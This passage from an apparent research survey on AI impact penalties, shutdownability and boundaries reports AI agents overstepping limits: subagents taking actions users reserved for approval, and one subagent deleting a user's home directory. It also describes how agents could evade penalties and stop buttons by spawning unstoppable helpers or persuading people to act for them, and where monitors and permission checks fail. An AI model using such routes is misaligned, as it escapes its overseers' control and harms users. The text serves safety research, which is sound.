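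This works because the second line makes something that the reward counts. If the helper makes only petrol engines, it never lowers the agent's reward, because the reward counts finished cars, so none of Holtman's agents has a reason to make the helper stoppable. A penalty on all unstoppable helpers would fix this, but Holtman points out that designers would then need tight definitions of which helpers the agent made and of what counts as stopping one. Holtman gives the example of a hobby club that the agent starts and subsidizes, where people build engines for its cars for fun. After the button is pressed, the agent should probably end the subsidy, but it's unclear whether it should also disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money.

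Without a definition, Holtman relies on the agent's own interests. An agent that doesn't know what it will need later does better with helpers it can stop and redirect, so it should usually build those even if they take more resources. That is plausible for an ordinary maximizer, but an attainable utility penalty favors helpers the agent can't command, because a machine that waits for orders raises the agent's measured abilities and so incurs a penalty. Three months later, Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) still listed autonomous helpers without a stop button among the remaining concerns.

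### Helpers that inherit the agent's limits

Nayebi requires every helper that a corrigible agent spawns to shut down on request, to leave the off switch alone, and to spawn only helpers that meet these same conditions. The last condition extends the rule to every later generation. To satisfy this condition, Nayebi defines spawning as an action that copies the agent's five objectives and their weights unchanged into the new process.

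Giving a helper its maker's goal doesn't always bind it to the same limits. Armstrong's helper shares its maker's goal but escapes the penalty, because the penalty refers only to the maker. An inherited penalty restrains a helper only if it refers to that helper. Nayebi's objectives depend on the actions and beliefs of the agent that holds them, so they should restrain a helper as long as the helper applies them to itself.

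Inheritance matters even more in Nayebi's February 2026 version of the paper, which uses the stepwise baseline. Under that baseline, an idle agent incurs no penalty for the work of a helper that is already running. The maker's low-impact objective therefore can't restrain the helper after launch, so the helper's own copy of that objective must.

Nayebi also bounds the effect of mistakes. Let $\varepsilon$ combine the errors in the learned objectives with the errors in the agent's planning. Over $T$ rounds, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most

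$$\varepsilon \, C \, \frac{\gamma^{-T} - 1}{\gamma^{-1} - 1},$$

where $C$ is smaller when the designers' safety margins are larger. At a discount factor of 0.9, the fraction is about 17 for 10 rounds and about 1,700 for 50, so a long deployment needs very small errors. The bound also covers only one agent's moves. With twenty helpers that each meet it, the chance that at least one fails could be up to twenty times as high.

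The rule applies only to helpers that the agent creates through the spawn action. It doesn't cover a machine that a robot assembles with ordinary movements, or a locksmith that the robot emails. The agent would still have to wait for a person's approval in those cases.

Inspecting a helper whose objectives someone has altered doesn't solve the problem either. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the conditions. Someone could write a helper that runs an arbitrary program and disables its own off switch if that program finishes. A checker that was always right about such helpers could determine, for any program, whether it ever finishes, which is known to be impossible. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, but a helper that misbehaves only after those steps will pass.

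*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that are neutral about when people shut them down. Such an agent has preferences between possible lives of the same length, but chooses at random between lives of different lengths. It therefore won't give up anything to postpone its shutdown, even if all it wants is more paperclips, as in one of Thornley's examples.

Thornley concedes it's hard to ensure that these agents always prefer helpers that people can shut down, but thinks that agents' ability to copy themselves helps designers. A software agent can copy itself exactly by copying its parameters, and the copy will be neutral too. To get a helper that is just as capable but not neutral, the agent would probably have to train one. It would then face its own alignment problem, since the new helper might not do what the agent wants. People could also watch for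 such training, and a neutral agent wouldn't use resources to hide it.

This argument is strongest for dispositions that training built into an agent's parameters. It is weaker for limits given in the agent's instructions, because an exact copy can start with different instructions. Neutrality also doesn't limit the number of copies. More copies can make more paperclips within a life of the same length, and people would have to find every copy to shut them all down.

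### Permissions that can only shrink

In computer security, anyone who passes on a permission may pass on less than they hold but never more, whatever the helper wants. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) applies this rule to an AI agent's permissions, task scope, budget and deadline. The budgets of helpers working at the same time must also add up to no more than the agent has left. Otherwise, an agent with $100 could give three helpers $50 each. A helper that needs wider authority has to get it from an independent source.

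*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that if a checkpoint verifies every step, no chain of delegation can permit an effect outside the original grant. The checks can be fast, taking about 0.22 milliseconds per handoff in one existing system the paper describes.

The rule can also cover helpers that the agent didn't build. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy problem" for cases where a caller with few permissions gets a more powerful program to act on its behalf. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) limits the program to permissions that every party in the chain holds. When acting for the household robot, software that can unlock any door in the city could then open only the doors that the robot may open.

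But a checkpoint works only if the helper can't produce the effect without passing it. An electronic lock can stay locked when the robot's helper requests entry, but the helper needs no permission to force the door with a crowbar. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) adds that a ceiling on permissions restricts what a helper can obtain from the system, not what its parent can tell it. For example, an agent that may read a confidential file can tell its helper what the file contains.

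### Whether limits survive delegation

Current AI products routinely launch helpers. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* says that Claude Code often starts subagents on its own. Each starts without the conversation history and can have its own permissions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) also observed Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 delegating without being told to. Delegation can be useful. In the same study, requiring six models to use subagents raised the average share of files they opened from 86.9% to 97.3%. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes Agent Swarm, for which Moonshot AI's Kimi team used reinforcement learning to train the main agent to divide up work. In one run in *Harness as a Language* (2026), agents handed a job on 65 times in succession.

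A subagent that starts fresh has only the information the coordinating agent gives it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a coordinator that had the name of the field that would hold an uploaded contract but left it out of its instructions. The coding subagent guessed three other names, and the finished tool never received the contract it was supposed to review.

Prohibitions can be lost in the same way. For *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks for preparatory work but reserves certain steps for later approval. For example, an agent may draft a referral letter but not fax it. Nobody in these tests tried to mislead the agents. Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, while teams with supervisors did so in 11.7%. The rate for these teams rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three.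 Networks of equal agents stayed at 0.7%, so the number of agents doesn't explain the difference. When the limit was lost, it was lost at the first handoff more than 70% of the time.

Putting a strong model in charge didn't prevent this. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role, the limit weakened or disappeared in 44.7% of runs, but the agents mostly avoided reserved actions anyway. Under supervisors, these teams took such actions in 1.0% of tasks, compared with 24.9% when Sol led workers running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano. Xu and colleagues also describe a July 2026 incident in which a user asked a coding agent running Sol to clean up one project directory and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory.

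A limit can also lose its force while remaining in the text. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the note an acting agent received after a reviewing agent had correctly spotted an obstacle, such as a missing approval. When the note left the matter for someone else to deal with, the requirement lost its force in 76.7% of cases, and the agent took the forbidden action in 60.8%. After repeated summarizing, these figures were 97.2% and 31.9%. Explicitly marking the obstacle as a reason to stop made the biggest difference. In one comparison, restoring that label alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while restating only the missing condition left them at 73.4%.

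Cryptographic signatures can protect a limit once someone has written it down correctly. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a coordinating agent turn the user's requirements into a signed list, and code then checked the final decision against it. With the small model Qwen3-8B, this reduced the rate of unsafe decisions under attack from 69.4% to 9.0%. But one misleading line inserted before the signing raised the rate from 14.6% to 37.5%, because the signature protected the wrong requirement.

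Another option is to give each helper the original text. In *Harness as a Language*, instructions disappeared or degraded over many handoffs even though the prompt told agents to copy them word for word, whereas passing a reference to the full history preserved them. However, Hu (2026) found in *The Delegation Danger Band* that inheriting the full history harmed some smaller models, which acted on conclusions the parent agent had already abandoned.

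Xu and colleagues compared the rule of shrinking permissions with a central check. With shrinking permissions, each agent could narrow the policy it passed on but not widen it. This eliminated reserved actions, but the agents narrowed the policy so far that it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required. With the central check, a separate monitor derived a policy from the user's original request and applied it to every agent's calls. The monitor blocked at most 3.5% of required calls. In runs where the experimenters automatically approved every request for confirmation, it reduced reserved actions for every model but didn't eliminate them.

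The monitor works without identifying which agents are helpers, so it avoids the question that Armstrong thought unanswerable. This is possible because every action in these tests goes through a tool that the monitor controls. The monitor could not block an action taken without such a tool, such as a locksmith opening a door after getting an email from the household robot.

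## Getting people to do what the agent is penalised for doing

An agent can get a person to act for it without building anything, for example by emailing a locksmith. Naiff and Goel regard helpers as one symptom of a wider fault, and they discuss persuading a human in only one sentence, without a worked example. In a footnote, they compare it to AI boxing, the problem of confining an AI that can still talk to the people able to let it out.

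We can work out which penalties a request defeats by treating the person as part of the environment. The agent's message is then an action, and the person's response is a possible effect of it. If a neighbour agrees to one request in five, the message has a 0.2 probability of leading to a world where the neighbour is willing, and otherwise leaves the world much as it was.

### A neighbour and a wall

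Suppose a garden wall shades the owner's tomatoes, and the household robot earns a reward of 1 when sunlight first reaches them. On turn 1 the robot asks the neighbour to demolish the wall. The neighbour agrees, and the wall falls on turn 3. The robot does nothing after asking. Nobody can rebuild the wall, and the discount factor is 0.9.

The first example is an attainable utility penalty with two auxiliary rewards, one for the robot standing in the kitchen and one for it standing at the front door. The wall isn't on the way to either place, so the robot can reach both as quickly after asking as after a turn of idling. The penalty is therefore zero on every turn, whatever the baseline. To use a sledgehammer, the robot would have to walk to the wall, which would change its distance from both places, but it can speak without moving.

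We can now add a reward of 10 for standing in the neighbour's shed, which the robot can reach only through a gap in the wall. After the request, the wall takes two turns to fall and the robot takes one to step through, so the shed is worth $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$. If the robot idles for a turn instead, it can still ask on the next turn and arrive one turn later than it would have, which is worth 6.561. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty for this goal is only the difference, 0.729, because the baseline already includes what the robot could do by asking a neighbour who would say yes.

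With relative reachability, the result depends on the baseline. Suppose the penalty tracks only two states, wall standing and wall down, and ignores how long it takes to reach them. Both states are reachable while the wall stands, but only "wall down" is reachable after it falls, so the average loss of reachability is 1/2.

| Penalty | Turn 1: robot asks | Turn 2 | Turn 3: wall falls | Each later turn |
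|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, kitchen and front door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relative reachability, stepwise baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, stepwise baseline with rollouts | 0.405 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the inaction baseline, the robot never asked and the wall still stands, so the penalty applies from turn 3 onwards. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is again not penalised for what happens while it idles.

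Rollouts catch the request when the robot makes it. In the projection that follows the request, the wall stands for two states and is then gone. By the weighted average that Krakovna and colleagues use, the reachability of a standing wall is

$$(1-0.9)(1+0.9) = 0.19,$$

compared with 1 in the projection without the request. The loss is 0.81, and averaging over the two states gives 0.405.

This is the same deterrent as for the sledgehammer. If the robot knocked the wall down itself on turn 1, it would earn 1 and incur a penalty of 0.5. If it asks the neighbour instead, the reward arrives two turns later, and both the reward and the penalty are multiplied by 0.81. A scaling factor above 2 therefore deters the robot from doing either. If the neighbour agrees only one time in five, the expected reward and the expected penalty fall by the same factor, so the threshold stays at 2.

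### Withdrawing the request

People can usually withdraw a request until someone acts on it. If the robot can call the neighbour off on turn 2 but no later, the figures for relative reachability don't change, because the wall counts as standing until it comes down and the rollout assumes an idle robot that never calls the neighbour off.

With attainable utility, being able to withdraw the request can remove the penalty entirely. Suppose the designers add a reward of 1 for every turn on which the wall stands, worth 10 in total if it stands forever. If the request is final, the wall stands for only two more states, worth $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$, and the robot incurs a penalty of 8.1 for asking. If the robot can still call the neighbour off, a robot that switched to protecting the wall would withdraw the request immediately and collect the full 10, so the penalty for asking is zero. On turn 2 the robot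 stays silent, which the stepwise baseline never penalizes, and on turn 3 the wall falls.

So even an auxiliary reward for the wall itself doesn't protect it. The neighbour's willingness to stop has the same role as the rule in Armstrong's construction that makes a helper dismantle itself if the agent changes goals. Rollouts restore most of the penalty, because an idle robot misses the chance to cancel. With rollouts, the penalty is 8.91 if the robot can withdraw its request and 9.72 if it can't.

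### How people differ from built helpers

If the robot gets a neighbour to act for it, it doesn't have to build a helper, so it avoids any penalty for the building steps. The neighbour already has hands, tools and perhaps a key to the house across the road.

Unlike a helper with a fixed program, a person can refuse. But asking takes little effort, and the robot can ask more than one person. If ten people would each independently agree with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one agrees is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%.

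More importantly, nobody can program a neighbour to respond to the agent's hypothetical policies, as Armstrong's helper does. A neighbour can respond only to what the robot says or visibly does, so the zero-penalty construction only partly works. Being able to call the neighbour off prevents a penalty for goals that the demolition would harm, but not for goals it would help. A robot that suddenly wanted to be in the shed would let the neighbour carry on, so the penalty of 0.729 remains.

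People's habits sometimes remove this penalty too. Suppose each turn is a day and the neighbour does heavy work only on Saturdays. The wall then falls on Saturday whether the robot asks on Thursday or Friday. The one-turn comparison gives zero for asking on Thursday, because the robot could idle that day, ask on Friday and get into the shed just as soon. Armstrong achieved the same effect by writing a delay into a helper's program, but here the robot only has to notice the neighbour's schedule. Rollouts would still detect the request, because in the projection where the robot never asks, the wall is still standing after Saturday.

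### Informing, requesting, paying, persuading and deceiving

None of these penalties depends on what the robot said to the neighbour, so a lie receives the same penalty as a polite request if both bring the wall down on the same turn. Most people would judge the two very differently, and philosophers have tried to explain why.

David Enoch, in *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), separates three ways of giving someone a reason to act. If the robot truthfully tells the neighbour that the wall is about to collapse onto a path, it makes the neighbour aware of a reason they already had to take it down, which Enoch calls epistemic reason-giving. If the robot offers £200, it triggers a reason the neighbour already had, to earn money, by changing the circumstances so that this reason now favours demolition. A plain request gives someone a reason they didn't have before, as in Enoch's example of a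 writer who asks someone to read a mediocre draft on a topic that doesn't interest them. *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests* describes such reasons as in some sense discretionary, which fits the ordinary view that the neighbour may say no.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion broadly, as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about its goals, offers facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person free to think them over. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief, as when the robot falsely says that the council has ordered the demolition. Coercion is separate, because it forcibly restricts the person's options.

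Other definitions draw the boundary of manipulation elsewhere. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find four elements in proposed definitions: an incentive to influence someone, an intent to do so, covertness and harm. They regard covertness as probably essential. On their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if not. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists continual nagging and threats to sulk as examples of manipulation, and the person being manipulated would almost certainly notice those.

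Truthfulness doesn't settle whether influence is manipulative either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by bringing up real recent crashes. A rival definition treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails as well.

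A designer who forbids the robot to manipulate people must therefore choose among disputed definitions of manipulation. The robot may still inform people, make requests, pay them and persuade them honestly, and each of these can lead them to take the wall down. How much of the blame people share when they freely agree is a separate question.

### Whether AI messages change what people do

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments that measured how much conversations with AI change people's actions as well as their opinions. The 14,779 participants, all adults in the UK, each had a text conversation with an AI model, lasting seven minutes on average. The researchers told the models to get the person to sign a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, without revealing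 that aim. A control group chatted about a neutral subject. Signing required a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The conversations that changed people's opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects across the conditions of each experiment. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was one of the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It still added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the others. The effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so a robot might do best to look for a neighbour who already dislikes the wall.

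*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers. After a text conversation, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average gift by about 21p. The 18 fundraisers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years, raised it by about 7p. When the researchers offered a new choice about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either. The effect wouldn't need to last for a robot that only needs someone to do one thing, such as demolish a wall.

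Akbulut and colleagues tested whether manipulative methods mattered. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations with people in the UK, the US and India about public policy, investments or health supplements. In one condition they told the model to use manipulative tactics, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. The study had 10,101 participants in total.

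In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative cues when it was told to use them, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. Yet both versions increased willingness to sign a petition by statistically indistinguishable amounts. The same was true of people's willingness to stake a small bonus on an investment. Neither version had a significant effect on behaviour in the health conversations, where participants found the model repetitive and the cards worked unusually well. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success.

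An agent banned from using manipulative tactics might therefore keep most of its influence. In all of these experiments, however, the researchers told the models to persuade paid participants to take small actions. The experiments don't measure how often an agent would recruit people on its own initiative to avoid a penalty, or how many people would demolish a wall for it.

### Removing the reason to influence people

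Designers could instead make influence over people worthless to the agent. In the method from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), designers first separate the delicate part of the world from the rest. The delicate part is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose, and a person's political beliefs may be an example. The designers then draw a causal diagram with arrows from the agent's action to whatever it affects, and on to the reward. The agent can have a reason to control a variable only if some path runs from its action through that variable to its reward.

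A path-specific objective removes the paths that run through the delicate part. When the agent evaluates an action $a$, it calculates the reward as though the delicate part $Z$ had developed as it would under a default action $\bar a$, such as doing nothing. It chooses $a$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})\,\bigr],$$

where $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate part as it would be under the default.

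Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate. It evaluates the short way as though the person were still there, assigns it no value, and takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

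For the household robot, the delicate part would be the neighbour's intentions. An ordinary agent values the request at 0.81, the discounted reward for the tomatoes. With the path-specific objective, the robot evaluates the request as though the neighbour had never heard it, so the wall stays up and the request is worth nothing. Sending a letter or building a machine to make the request would also be worth nothing, because those paths pass through the neighbour's intentions too. Designers can mark a neighbour's intentions as delicate in advance, which they can't easily do with a helper that doesn't exist yet.

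The method removes the motive for influence, but the agent can still influence people unintentionally. If a chance remark by the robot would lead the neighbour to demolish the wall, the objective gives the robot no reason to keep quiet. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm it. Users' preferences were not stable in their simulated recommendation system, because users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed this drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift.

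Designers also face practical obstacles. They need a causal diagram of the real world and a way to observe what people believe or intend. Beyond a single turn, experiments alone can't identify the effect along the chosen paths, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

The designers also have to decide which parts of a person count as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. Carroll and colleagues point out that much useful software works by influencing people, often with their consent. A program that chooses mathematics exercises is useless unless it changes what students believe. Similarly, if the designers treat everyone's intentions as delicate, the household robot has no reason to ask its owner to move a chair that blocks its path.

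## What counts as crossing a boundary

A path-specific objective protects whichever part of a person the designers mark as delicate, whereas a boundary rule is meant to protect the person's whole interior without anyone having to find out what they prefer. The rule must forbid the household robot from drugging the neighbor across the road but allow it to say good morning, although both actions change the neighbor's brain. Andrew Critch and David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, have each proposed a definition of boundary crossing that distinguishes these actions.

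### Four parts and four missing arrows

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, starts from the complete state of the world at each turn, in full detail, and assumes that the next state depends only on the present one. He splits that state into four parts, leaving nothing out and counting nothing twice:

- the environment $E$
- perception $P$, the features of the boundary that the environment mainly controls, such as the light falling on the occupant's eyes
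- action $A$, the features of the boundary that the interior mainly controls, such as the movements of the occupant's hands
- the interior $V$, which Critch calls the viscera

Perception and action together make up the boundary. From one turn to the next, any part could in principle influence any other. With a perfect boundary, four of these causal arrows are missing. The environment has no direct effect on the interior or on action, and the interior has no direct effect on the environment or on perception. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) gives the example of a light shone at someone: it activates the eyes, and the eyes then send information to the brain. (A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens one part of a model off from the rest.)

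Real boundaries leak, since people catch viruses from the air and their brain waves spread into the surroundings. Critch therefore measures how far a system falls short of the ideal. He uses the conditional mutual information $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, the number of bits by which learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$ for someone who already knows $Z$. Infiltration is

$$\text{Infil} = \operatorname*{Agg}_t \; I\bigl((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\bigr),$$

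and exfiltration, the leak in the other direction, is

$$\text{Exfil} = \operatorname*{Agg}_t \; I\bigl((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid A_t,P_t,E_t\bigr).$$

Mind-reading would be exfiltration, because the interior would affect the outside world without the person doing anything. "Agg" combines the turns into one number, and Critch leaves open whether to use an average, a discounted average or the maximum. The choice matters because a single leak of 1 bit in 1,000 turns gives an average of 0.001 bits but a maximum of 1 bit.

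### The decision rule and the paramecia

Critch's definition of a living system also requires the boundary and interior to make decisions that keep the system going. He represents these decisions by a decision rule $r$, which gives probabilities for the next interior and action based on the present interior, action and perception. The rule describes what the system does, whether or not that is sensible.

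The rule has no access to the environment, so it can be exactly right only if infiltration is zero. There is a closer connection if one measures the rule's error by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of Critch's two suggestions, which counts the extra bits of surprise that come from predicting with the wrong probabilities. The smallest error that any rule can achieve on turn $t$ is then

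$$\min_r \, \mathbb{E}\Bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(T_t \,\|\, r\bigr)\Bigr] = I\bigl((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\bigr),$$

where $T_t$ gives the true probabilities for someone who also knows the environment. The right side is that turn's infiltration. The best rule averages over everything the environment might be doing, and its remaining error is what knowledge of the environment would have removed.

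Living systems sometimes open their boundaries on purpose. Critch imagines two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that exchange DNA. Alex's decision rule leads it to open up. If Alex leaves Bailey's rule working, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, Alex's DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it, because Bailey made the decision. For Critch, respecting a boundary means letting the system inside it keep deciding for itself. He compares this with the respect for autonomy in the Belmont Report, a code of ethics for research on human subjects.

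The formula for infiltration has no such exception. If Alex's DNA reaches Bailey's interior without first registering in Bailey's perception, the score is positive, even if Bailey was willing. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* drops the distinction and defines boundary violations as infiltration across human Markov blankets.

### One bit of sedative

Suppose the only thing that can change about the occupant's interior is whether the occupant is awake. The household robot tosses a coin. On heads, it releases a sedative into the house that the occupant can't perceive and that puts them to sleep one turn later. On tails, it does nothing. Someone who knows the occupant's current interior, action and perception, but not how the coin landed, has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the occupant will be awake next turn. Knowing the coin's result as well would reduce that uncertainty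 to 0, so the infiltration is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit.

Suppose the robot has no sedative and just calls out the result. The occupant hears it on one turn and on the next believes that the coin landed heads, or tails. The occupant's perception already includes the result, so also knowing the coin removes no further uncertainty about the belief, and the infiltration is $0 - 0 = 0$. A threat or a year of propaganda would also score 0 if it arrived through the ears. One commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* objected that it is little comfort to know that an attacker can hijack you only through the usual channel.

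If the robot always releases the sedative, the score is 0 again. Nobody is uncertain about what will happen, so there is no uncertainty for the environment to remove. When the robot releases it with probability $q$, the infiltration is

$$-q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q),$$

which is 1 bit at $q = 0.5$ and 0.08 bits at both 0.01 and 0.99. A robot that had to keep infiltration low could do so by making up its mind. The score also depends on whose probabilities one uses. A designer who has read the robot's program and knows that it will release the sedative gets 0, and one who has no idea gets 1 bit.

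The robot can leave the decision to the coin and still bring the score to 0 by calling out "heads" as it releases the sedative. The occupant now hears the result, so an observer who knows what the occupant hears can predict the sleep, although the word did not cause it. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) describes the general fault. When one variable is a copy of another, the conditional mutual information is zero, however strongly the first influences the outcome.

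### Measures based on interventions

Ay and Polani's *Information Flows in Causal Networks* defines the strength of a causal effect through imagined interventions, in which someone sets a variable by hand and sees what changes. Suppose an experimenter plays the word "heads" or "tails" to the occupant regardless of the coin. The occupant still falls asleep only when the air contains sedative, so the announcement no longer hides anything and the score returns to 1 bit.

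This does not help with the sedative that the robot always releases, because the measure still weights each setting of the environment by its probability. Janzing and colleagues propose another intervention-based measure, which also gives 0 here. They distinguish a variable's factual influence, which depends on how much the variable actually varies, from its potential influence. Potential influence is the channel capacity, the most information that could pass if one chose the probabilities freely. They prefer to measure factual influence, partly because the effects of rare events are hard to estimate from sparse data.

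| What the robot does | Infiltration | Intervention measure, actual probabilities | Capacity of the direct path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the sedative on heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only calls out the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always releases the sedative | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Releases it on heads and calls out the result | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Capacity gives the right answer in all four cases, but it would also be 1 for a robot that had the sedative and never used it. To judge what the robot did, the designer has to compare it with a specific alternative, as a drug trial compares taking a drug with not taking it. The chance of sleep is 1 if the robot releases the sedative and 0 if it doesn't, and this difference of 1 doesn't depend on how often the robot releases it. The designer has to choose the alternative, which is the same problem as choosing a baseline for an impact penalty.

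It can also be unclear which agent caused a crossing. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, study cases where two sources jointly determine an outcome. Suppose two robots each toss a coin, and a machine releases the sedative only if exactly one coin lands heads. An observer who sees only one coin learns nothing about whether the occupant will sleep, so each robot scores 0 bits. If the observer already knows the other coin, each robot scores 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits when the outcome changed by only one. James and colleagues conclude that the bit comes from both sources together and shouldn't be assigned to either.

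### Piercing as prediction error

Davidad proposed a different definition in the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), under which a boundary divides up a simplified causal model of the world rather than physical space. An action pierces the boundary if it makes that model's predictions worse than they would have been without the action. The model's predictions are judged against those of the best model that has the same parts but allows any causal arrow between them. The robot is therefore not blamed when people are merely hard to predict, because both models then make the same mistakes.

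Suppose the simplified model gives an alert person a 1% chance of being asleep on the next turn. If the robot releases the sedative and the person falls asleep, that model's surprise is $-\log_2 0.01$, or 6.64 bits. The model with extra arrows accounts for the sedative and predicts the sleep correctly, so the gap between the two models is 6.64 bits. If the robot does nothing, the gap is $-\log_2 0.99$, about 0.01 bits. Releasing the sedative therefore raises the gap by over 6.6 bits, even if the robot was always going to release it or announced that it would.

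This works only if the simplified model stays fixed. If someone refitted it to a world where the robot sedates the occupant every day at noon, the model would predict sleep at noon and the error would disappear, just as infiltration did. Davidad's examples refer to typical people and normal operating conditions, which suggests a fixed model, but someone has to decide what is typical.

Davidad gave a verdict on each of seven cases that a commenter asked about. Speaking to someone and distracting them probably doesn't pierce the boundary. Davidad sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch, and judges an influence by whether it takes the usual route through the senses. A sound that damages the ear would pierce the boundary, and so would certain stimuli far stronger than the model allows for.

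Advertising was a harder case. A robot might offer someone a bad trade that they are sure to accept because they have just seen another company's advertisement. The robot has definitely not pierced their boundary, because it did nothing to corrupt their tendencies. If the robot itself showed them the advertisement, it might have pierced their boundary. Ordinary advertising fits a model of how people normally influence one another, yet davidad considers it already pretty bad and calls this a weak point of the concept. One suggested remedy is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people at all, and to have AI supervisors of roughly human ability reject any action that carries a meaningful message. Another is to add a separate criterion for deception, which would require a model of what people believe.

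Destroying all of a person's food almost surely doesn't cross the boundary, and giving them free food probably doesn't either, as long as they can refuse it. Enclosing their house in concrete while they are inside probably does, because the model predicts that people can walk from one street to the next. If the person were already a prisoner, more concrete would add no prediction error and so wouldn't count.

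The verdicts on food and concrete are hard to reconcile. A model of typical people could just as well expect them to find dinner, in which case destroying the food would also raise the model's error. The verdict seems to depend on which abilities the modeller includes. Davidad deals with starvation differently, by adding a few positive goals to the boundary rule, such as supplying clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere livable.

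Davidad holds that withholding a cure from a dying person is definitely not a violation, because failing to help has no counterfactual impact. Another commenter asked whether that still holds when the disease is about to break through the boundary and the cure would stop it. A discussion under *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) raises a larger case, in which an AI runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to, then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive, all without intruding on anyone. The compilation's author replied that breaking an agreement to support people would be a kind of theft, but this covers the case only if the AI had made such an agreement.

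### Consent to a crossing

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad explains that the present definition lacks a way for people to open their boundaries to each other. Without one, an overzealous AI protector would stop a surgeon from cutting through a patient's skin to remove a tumour, even with the patient's agreement, and neither of them could do anything about it. The AI might not treat the tumour either. According to a summary of davidad's plan quoted in the compilation, such an AI could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary.

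Davidad credits Critch with the idea of "boundary protocols", which would govern such openings. Davidad thinks they would be strictly better than the present definition if they worked, but doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

Critch's treatment of the paramecia looks like a start, since the patient, like Bailey, decides to open up. But a decision rule describes whatever a system does, including its mistakes. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* pointed out that cells generally let viruses in through their membranes, rather than viruses forcing their way in. The commenter couldn't see how this differs from taking in nutrients without referring to the cell's preferences.

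Critch offers a partial answer by also requiring that the cell's decision rule keep working afterwards. Nutrients sustain that rule, but a virus that takes over the cell does not. This requirement protects survival more than consent, though. It would count euthanasia as a violation even when the person had asked for it, a case a reader raised in reply to davidad. The same reader asked how much alcohol one may serve a guest before it becomes a violation. The guest may agree to every glass while becoming less and less able to decide.

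### Objections to the definitions

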